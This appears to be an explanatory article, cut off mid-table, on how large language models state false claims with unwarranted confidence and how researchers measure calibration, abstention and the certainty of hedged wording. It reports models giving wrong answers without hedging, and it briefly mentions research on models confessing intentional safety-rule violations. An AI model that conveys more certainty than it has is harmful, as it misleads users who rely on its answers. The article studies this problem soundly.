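# Why large language models state false claims with unwarranted confidence, and how authoritative style makes this worse

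## What confidence means in a language model, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. Many of their answers are correct, but the false ones are often just as fluent and specific. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true.

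In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the replies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). GPT-5 replied that the letters "can stand for different things" and offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are wrong, and none of the replies contained "I don't know" or a request for more context. One real expansion is PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues presented in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024).

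Whether the three models were confident depends on what "confident" means for a program that computes probabilities. The replies sound sure, but they do not show how much probability each model assigned to its own words, or what percentage it would have given if asked how confident it was.

### How a chat model is made

The first stage of building a chat model is pretraining. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not check whether the text is true. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to continue with a date, because dates usually follow such words, even if the training text never mentioned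 this birthday.

To write an answer, the program usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train it on example conversations that contain good answers, and then on human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score predicts approval, and people who cannot check a claim may well approve of a false one. Still, Kalai, Nachum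 and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, credit RLHF and related methods with reducing some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### Internal, stated and worded confidence

Internal confidence is how likely an answer is according to the model's own probabilities, or according to the agreement between its repeated answers. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens:

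$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers small products just because they are long, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a length-adjusted confidence of 0.6. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that even on multiple-choice questions, the result depends on decisions such as which tokens count as the answer.

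The other way to measure internal confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 more answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. Internal confidence is one minus the share of contradictions. For example, if the original answer is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, "August 4, 1961" agrees with it and "1962" contradicts it. This method compares meanings, so differences in phrasing don't affect the result, but it requires many runs for every question.

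Stated confidence is the number or level a model gives when asked how sure it is. Worded confidence is how certain the answer sounds to a reader, whether or not it contains a number. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would assign to the claim based on the response alone. To turn a hedge such as "probably" into a score, researchers collect ratings from people, fit a scale to a small set of examples, or have another language model judge it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes these techniques and warns that a hedge may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows.

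The confidence a model has internally, the confidence it states, and the confidence a reader infers from its wording can all differ for the same answer. Suppose a user asks when a certain railway bridge opened, and a model answers, "The bridge opened in 1912." (The figures here are invented.) The model gives 1912 in 9 of 20 further runs, so its internal confidence is 45%. Asked for a percentage, it outputs 85%. A reader who sees only the flat sentence might be 97% confident in the date, and has no way to discover the 45%. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about chat models in general: internal certainty is hidden in the computation, and the assertiveness of the language is the main sign of certainty available to users.

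The confidence of a model's wording does not always match the consistency of its answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each time without hedging, although his birthday is in autumn. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly chose looking into sunlight as the way to bring on a sneeze, and its repeated answers agreed. But its wording included "I think" and "not completely confident", and the confidence score based on that wording dropped.

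Agreement between a model's answers does not prove that they are true. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by a Claude Sonnet model, sampling three more answers for each. Four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors recurred in all three new answers, including a false account of where the ambulance originated. The numbers are small, but they show that sampling again can produce the same misconception in different words.

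Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence best predicts whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier work that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on hard multiple-choice questions and got the best results from hedges in the wording, as scored by a separate model. Small models inflated this result because they often failed to follow the instructions, and the scoring model tended to mark such responses as uncertain. Many of those responses happened to be wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which measure performs best can depend on how the comparison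 is set up, even for the same answers. It is therefore safest to read a result about "confidence" as applying only to the signal tested and the method used to measure it.

A single score also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. The question may be ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may lack the knowledge to answer it (epistemic uncertainty). GPT-5's remark that PGGB "can stand for different things" acknowledged ambiguity but didn't indicate that the model's subsequent expansion of the acronym was unfounded.

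### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration and overconfidence are properties of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

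To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into *M* groups of similar confidence. In each group they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then they average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. The result is the calibration error, usually under the name expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

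Here *N* is the number of answers and *B*ₘ is one of the groups. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%, and gets 30 right in each group. The 90% group is only 60% accurate, a gap of 0.30. The 60% group is also 60% accurate, so it has no gap. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, all of it due to overconfidence.

The confidence figures in this example also lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Both groups are right equally often, so a user who kept only the 90% answers would still find 40% of them wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect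 separation.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The table compares the example with two other invented sets of 100 answers. Every set has 60 right answers.

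| Confidence of the answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 90% (30 right), 50 at 60% (30 right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 100 at 60% (60 right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 50 at 90% (45 right), 50 at 60% (15 right) | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.81 |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the set with 60% confidence for every answer to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. That set is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user tell which answers are correct. The set in the bottom row has the same calibration error as the original example, but in this set a user who kept only the 90% answers would cut the error rate from 40% to 10%.

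A model with better discrimination loses fewer correct answers when it withholds its errors. Yona and colleagues review earlier studies and find that AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining (declining to answer when its confidence is low), this model would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%.

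None of the three measures is enough alone. The calibration error depends on how many groups the answers are sorted into and where the groups' edges fall, and a model can bring it close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it stays the same if every confidence rises by ten points. All three measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is easy for a date but hard for a page of advice that mixes true claims with doubtful ones. This is one reason so much of the research uses short factual questions and multiple-choice tests.

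### Errors, hallucinations and lies

An error is any output that is not valid. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, give the example of "Greatings", a misspelling that misleads nobody. A hallucination is an error that is plausible, false and presented as true. Yona and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, define a hallucination as a confident error. Under their definition, the same false claim with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis that the reader can check.

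The number of hallucinations researchers count depends on how they define the term. Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination, with the example of a hypothetical model whose answers are all wrong and all carry a confidence of 0%. Its calibration error is zero, but they would count every answer as a hallucination. Under the definition of Yona, Geva and Matias, none would be, because every answer comes with a warning. The disagreement is partly about how readers treat such warnings. Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard them, and for those users a labelled falsehood does much the same damage as an unlabelled one.

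A hallucination differs from a lie because it requires neither a belief that the statement is false nor an intention to deceive. Yona and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess intentional violations of safety rules, but the training did not generalize to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model cannot learn to report an error that it does not internally represent as one. They call a wrong answer an "honest mistake" when the model's internal confidence in it is high. The three birthdays do not fit that description, because the disagreement between the attempts was a sign of doubt. By giving only the dates, the model failed to convey information that its own outputs contained, but this is not evidence that it intended to deceive.

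### The kinds of study that bear on the question

Developers publish little on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had some. Their review was illustrative rather than comprehensive. Most of the measurements discussed below therefore come from separate research, and the methods differ considerably in what they can establish.

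Tests with known answers let researchers compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, but users seldom ask a chat model for a percentage. Studies of wording examine the text users do see, but they rely on a person or another model to judge how certain it sounds. Both methods can show that models are overconfident, but they don't explain why. Mathematical work offers explanations. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, derive hallucinations from the statistics of pretraining and from tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Such proofs apply only where their assumptions hold. Training experiments test possible causes by changing the data or the reward and measuring the model again, and studies of model internals look for signs of uncertainty in the network's activity before any words appear.

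Measuring how a model's expressed confidence affects people requires separate evidence. In experiments, researchers can show some readers a hedged answer and others an unhedged one and compare how much each group relies on it, but the stakes are rarely those of a real decision. Records of real use involve real stakes. Tao and colleagues, for example, mention the New York lawyer who submitted case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Such a court record proves that the harm occurred, but researchers can't use it to calculate a rate, because nobody counts the false answers that went unnoticed or the doubtful ones that a user stopped to check.

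## Tests that ask models how sure they are

Some tests use questions with known answers and compare the model's numerical confidence ratings with its accuracy. Others omit the ratings, let the model answer "I don't know," and count how often it gives a wrong answer instead.

### Stated confidence against accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses so that they could not simply pick the most striking results afterwards. On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability for every option. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, and that probability as its stated confidence.

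The models' average confidence in their answers was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. This gap varied widely between question sets. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy was only 58.6%. They did well and were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension questions, with the exception of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

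The models were also overconfident on HaluEval, a set of questions with answers supplied. The model only has to give the probability that the supplied answer is correct. Half of the answers in HaluEval are deliberately false. About 52% of those that Michael and colleagues scored were true, but the models' average confidence was higher than that.

The figures cover only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. The remaining puzzles may be easier than the full set, because some responses were excluded for being incomplete, and long, difficult puzzles are more likely to produce incomplete responses.

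### A test with a known level of difficulty

A logic puzzle differs from a science question in many ways besides difficulty, so these sets cannot isolate how difficulty affects confidence. Michael and colleagues built a new test, LifeEval, to isolate this effect. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within a set margin of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Almost any sensible guess for a man who has reached 80 will be right to within 20 years, but a guess for a newborn boy will seldom be right to within one.

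The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess *k* with a margin of *r* years, about a person of sex *s* who has reached age *a*, it is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The model's score on a question is this probability, so it does not depend on when one particular person happened to die. The life tables also give the best possible guess and its chance of being right. That chance is the ceiling on the score for that question, and a lower ceiling means a harder question. The ceiling averages 56.8% over the whole test.

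With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The same models were far too confident on the hardest questions and not confident enough on the easiest.

Psychologists know this pattern from people as the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues trace it back to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977. Much of it can arise without any special tendency to overstate confidence on hard questions. Between the hardest and the easiest margin, the chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Confidence that rises only about half as much as accuracy will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If both changed linearly between the two results,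 they would be equal at about 66%. The same models would therefore show no overconfidence on average on a set of LifeEval questions at that level, overconfidence on a harder set, and underconfidence on an easier one.

Random error in the confidence figures shifts results in the same direction, because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. If an answer has a 92% chance of being right, the stated figure can be at most eight points too high, but it can be up to 92 points too low. Errors therefore tend to lower the average stated confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones.

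Researchers can accidentally exaggerate the effect if they classify questions as hard because models got them wrong. Models miss some questions of ordinary difficulty by chance, and confidence that was reasonable for those questions then looks inflated next to the low accuracy. LifeEval avoids this problem by using life tables to set the difficulty before any model answers, and it still found that stated confidence responded too weakly to difficulty.

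A single figure such as "nine points overconfident" therefore depends on the test's mix of hard and easy questions as well as on the model. This doesn't help someone who asks a hard question and sees 34% confidence attached to a guess that has a 10% chance of being right.

### Whether reasoning helps

Five of the 11 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues call the other six "chat" models, although both kinds are chat models in the sense used so far. On LifeEval, the two groups guessed almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they judged their guesses.

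| Model | Type | Score (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.124 | 0.782 |
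| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| All five reasoning models | | 54.2 | 53.5 | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| All six chat models | | 52.8 | 66.5 | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The slope in the last column shows how much overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A model whose guesses are close to the best possible, and whose confidence follows the difficulty perfectly, would have a slope of 0. If it gave the same confidence every time, each extra point of difficulty would add a point of overconfidence, and the slope would be 1. Claude Haiku 3's slope is very close to 1. Its guesses were nearly as good as any model's, but its confidence hardly depended on whether it had to be right to within one year or 20.

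The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also rounded less often, with multiples of five making up 61% of their percentages, compared with 91% for the chat models. But rounding doesn't explain poor calibration, since Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of the time and had a calibration error of only 0.063.

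The study cannot show that reasoning before answering makes stated confidence more accurate, because the chat models also wrote out their reasoning on LifeEval, as the instructions asked every model to do. The two groups differ in whether they were trained for long reasoning, but they may also differ in other ways, such as size and age. The closest to a fair comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed from the same base model. R1's calibration error was a quarter of V3's. That fits the idea that training for reasoning helps, at least on a task like LifeEval, where the model can work out the odds from well-known statistics. A model that is unsure of the date of a treaty has no comparable way to calculate its confidence.

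Written reasoning also makes it harder to compare a model's stated confidence with its internal confidence. Michael and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated figures, and their calibration errors were similar, though often slightly worse. But before giving its final answer, the model had often already written something like "the answer should be C". The probability of the token "C" was then high because the model was repeating itself, whatever its reasons for choosing C.

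### Tests that let the model decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model admits to gaps in its knowledge, which is what people who use models for facts mostly want to know. The team built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded ambiguous ones, and the developers tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

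The model has no search engine or documents. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that declining is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into four classes. For a question about the heat content of coke, for example, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted.

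Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues compute an overall score, the Omniscience Index, from them:

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The idea builds on SimpleQA, a 2024 benchmark by Wei and colleagues that also had a separate class for questions the model did not attempt. When Jackson and colleagues published their test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by declining every question. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

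Jackson and colleagues describe the benchmark as a measure of calibration, but it doesn't use stated percentages. Its index combines how many facts a model can recall, how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and how sure it must be before it answers. Two models that separate right from wrong answers equally well can get quite different results because one must be surer before it answers.

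### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

The number that people quote most often from this benchmark is the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It measures how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the true one, not the share of its answers that are false.

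Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined or was partly right on the remaining 6%. The April 2026 edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, confirms this calculation by giving GPT-5.5 an index of 20, which is 57 minus 37.

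Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* claims that the model produced 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer. That figure comes from dividing 86 by 57, but these are percentages with different denominators. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about two wrong answers for every three right ones.

The same conversion works for other models. Where the published figures omit the accuracy or the hallucination rate, it can be calculated from the index. The next table gives the results as shares of all questions, except in the last column, which gives the share of wrong answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. That share is closer to what a reader needs to know once the model has answered.

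| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Launch, November 2025* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| *April 2026* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
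| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| *Version 1.1, October 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most questions, which kept its hallucination rate down to the second lowest in the table. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right, and its share of wrong answers was the largest in the table. Jackson and colleagues class it as a model with lower knowledge and higher reliability. That is fair if reliability means the ability to pass a question on to a search tool, but misleading if it means that the model's answers can be trusted.

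The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 50% (30 of the 60 questions it did not get right). If its developers teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 60 right, still gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 75% (30 of 40). This is one reason to consider accuracy when comparing hallucination rates. It may partly explain the high rates of very knowledgeable models such as GPT-5.5, but it cannot fully explain them, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.5 and gave about two fifths fewer wrong answers.

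### The newest models

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's later models fell within a few months from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Because the newer model answered more questions correctly, the share of wrong answers among all questions fell slightly more than the hallucination rate, to roughly half its former level. A model can evidently give far fewer false answers without losing correct ones, though the figures don't show how OpenAI achieved this.

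Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before, and results from the two versions are not comparable. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some of them are public, and a developer could in principle train a model on those. But for the 86 models tested at launch, the average difference between scores on public and private questions was only 0.2 points, so such training does not seem to have distorted the scores.

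Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 answered nine more questions per hundred correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it was also wrong on 22% of all questions, against 5%, because it attempted nearly all of them. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who will check every answer anyway may prefer Claude Fable 5.1 for its extra correct answers, but a reader who won't check is better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines to answer more often.

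A model can always avoid false statements by answering little. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, 4%, but is not among the top three on the overall score, which is possible only if it got fewer than half of the questions right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, is an extreme case. It had a hallucination rate of 1% in the September 2026 edition of the old leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and by the same arithmetic, it must have left more than half of the questions without a full answer.

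Unlike LifeEval, that leaderboard also reports results for the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the more expensive "xhigh" setting. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right at its highest setting and 66% at the one below. Past a certain point, more reasoning seems to do little for factual recall or for the decision to decline. This makes sense if the model lacks the fact, since reasoning can't recover the name of a court case it never learned. However, these comparisons are all between high settings, so they don't show how the same models would do without reasoning.

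### The distance from ordinary use

Users seldom ask a chat model for a percentage, and they seldom tell it that declining is better than guessing. AA-Omniscience gives every model that instruction. Without it, the same models may well decline less often, so the test may understate how often they guess in ordinary conversations. But its developers also selected difficult questions and allowed no web search, which makes errors more likely. The 37% of wrong answers from GPT-5.5 is therefore not an estimate of how often the model misinforms its users, and there is no simple way to adjust the figure to produce one.

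LifeEval has a similar limitation. A stated confidence of 34% is useful to someone who sees it, but the model gave it because it was instructed to give a number from 0 to 1. In 54 cases across the study, a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Michael and colleagues considered these hedges promising for users but left them out of the analysis because their plan had no rule for turning words into a score.

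## Studies of how certain the wording sounds

Unlike Michael and colleagues, other researchers have built rules for turning words like "maybe" into numbers, which let them test the text a chat model normally produces.

### How researchers score a sentence

The most direct method is to ask people what a phrase means. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reproduces ratings that Fagen-Ulmschneider collected for 16 common hedges. The median rating was 70% for both "likely" and "probably", and 2% for "almost no chance". People disagree more about some phrases than others. For "improbable", the middle half of the ratings ran from 5% to 22%.

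Researchers can't collect human ratings for every answer in a large test, so they automate the scoring. One way, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is to draw up a list of hedges with a score for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes the phrases, and a smaller model writes 20 sentences using each one. The sentences make unverifiable claims, which should keep a scorer's knowledge of the subject from affecting the result. Evaluator models then rate every sentence repeatedly, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The researchers fit a curve to the scores, so the list also records how much the ratings of a phrase vary.

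A list of hedges misses certainty that comes from the rest of the sentence, as in "The evidence is overwhelming". Classifiers and language models can score the whole passage instead. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven such scorers on 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing. Fourteen people had rated the texts for assertiveness, and a single rater's scores correlated with the average at about 0.7. The best scorer, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on these ratings, had less than half the error of earlier methods.

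The scorer did less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Ghafouri and colleagues trained it on four sources and tested it on the fifth, its average squared error was about 1.08 on a standardized scale, where giving every text the average rating would normally produce an error of about 1. Liu and Cohan later tested eight models on the same 800 texts without special training. The best was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings. It matched people much more closely on standard hedges, giving sentences containing "likely" an average score of 0.71. Automatic scores are therefore safer for short answers with a familiar hedge than for long passages of argument.

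### When a flat sentence hides disagreement

Suppose a model answers a question about a lighthouse with "It opened in 1874." (This example is invented.) In ten further runs, four answers agree with that date and six contradict it, so the model's internal confidence is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The sentence contains no hedge, so its worded confidence is close to 1. Yona and colleagues measure the mismatch with a faithfulness score:

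$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of claims in the answer, dec(*A*ᵢ) is the worded confidence of claim *A*ᵢ, and conf(*A*ᵢ) is the model's internal confidence in it. If worded confidence is 1, the lighthouse answer scores 0.4. "It may have opened in 1874" would score 0.9 if readers took it to mean a 50% chance. If all ten runs had agreed on 1874, the same hedge would lower the score from 1 to 0.5.

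Comparing wording with accuracy can give a different result from scoring its faithfulness. If the lighthouse did open in 1874, an accuracy test counts the unhedged sentence as a success, even though most of the runs gave another date. A misconception that recurs in every run gets a perfect faithfulness score when the model states it without hedging.

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on two sets of short factual questions. PopQA asks about people and works, many of them obscure, and Natural Questions consists of real user queries. When told only to answer in one sentence, none of the models hedged. But their answers often varied between runs, and the highest average internal confidence on PopQA was about 0.8.

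To compare models, the researchers averaged each model's scores across ten levels of internal confidence, giving each level equal weight. Otherwise, a model with mostly high confidence could score well without ever hedging. A model that never hedges averages 0.5, and the five models averaged between 0.52 and 0.57.

Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped only in some cases. Gemini Ultra rose to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four worked examples to the instruction raised GPT-4 Turbo from 0.58 to 0.63 on PopQA but dropped Gemini Ultra back to 0.53. The models hedged, but their hedges bore little relation to their internal confidence. The scores miss part of the instruction's effect because they leave out questions a model declined to answer, and the request to hedge raised the share of those from 1% to 10%.

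### The tone of longer explanations

A one-sentence answer leaves little room for tone. In 2024, Ghafouri and colleagues made an early attempt to measure tone at scale in longer text, using a collection of 12,800 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. GPT-4 judged whether statements were true and explained its verdicts. The team estimated GPT-4's certainty from the uncertainty scores it gave its own verdicts, after adjusting those scores on a separate set of statements. Because this estimate depends partly on what the model reported, it is not a pure measure of internal confidence.

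The correlation between the model's estimated certainty and the assertiveness of its explanations was 0.3. Explanations often stayed assertive when certainty was low. To check the automatic assertiveness scores, the researchers asked 467 Americans to rate four explanations each, from "not at all assertive" to "extremely assertive". Their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.59, but with the model's estimated certainty at only 0.15.

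The second correlation, 0.15, is partly due to the survey's design, because it covers both the original explanations and GPT-4o's rewrites of each one, one more assertive and one less. The tone of the rewrites came from the researchers' instructions, which weakens any link between tone and the model's certainty. For the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.19, still weak and not statistically significant.

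An assertiveness rating of six out of ten also doesn't mean that a reader thinks the claim has a 60% chance of being true. The correlations show that tone followed certainty only loosely, but they can't show how far tone exceeded certainty. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested whether tone and certainty rise and fall together. They call their results the most extensive evidence so far of this mismatch, while Liu and Cohan describe the study as small-scale.

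### Whether each hedge has its own meaning

The faithfulness score assumes that a model should use hedges as people do. But if a model always used "perhaps" when its internal confidence was about 90%, a reader who learned this pattern could still interpret its answers. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges this consistently.

They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets, with instructions to answer briefly and express uncertainty with at most one hedge per sentence. They estimated the internal confidence of each sentence from repeated answers, much as Yona and colleagues did. A hedge's value is the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it:

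$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S_E}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

MIC stands for "marker internal confidence", *E* is the hedge, and *S*_E is the number of sentences *s* in which *E* occurs. Liu and Cohan calculated MIC separately for each model and dataset, and left out hedges that occurred fewer than ten times. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker with its own value. The next table shows the values of six hedges on three of the datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

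| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
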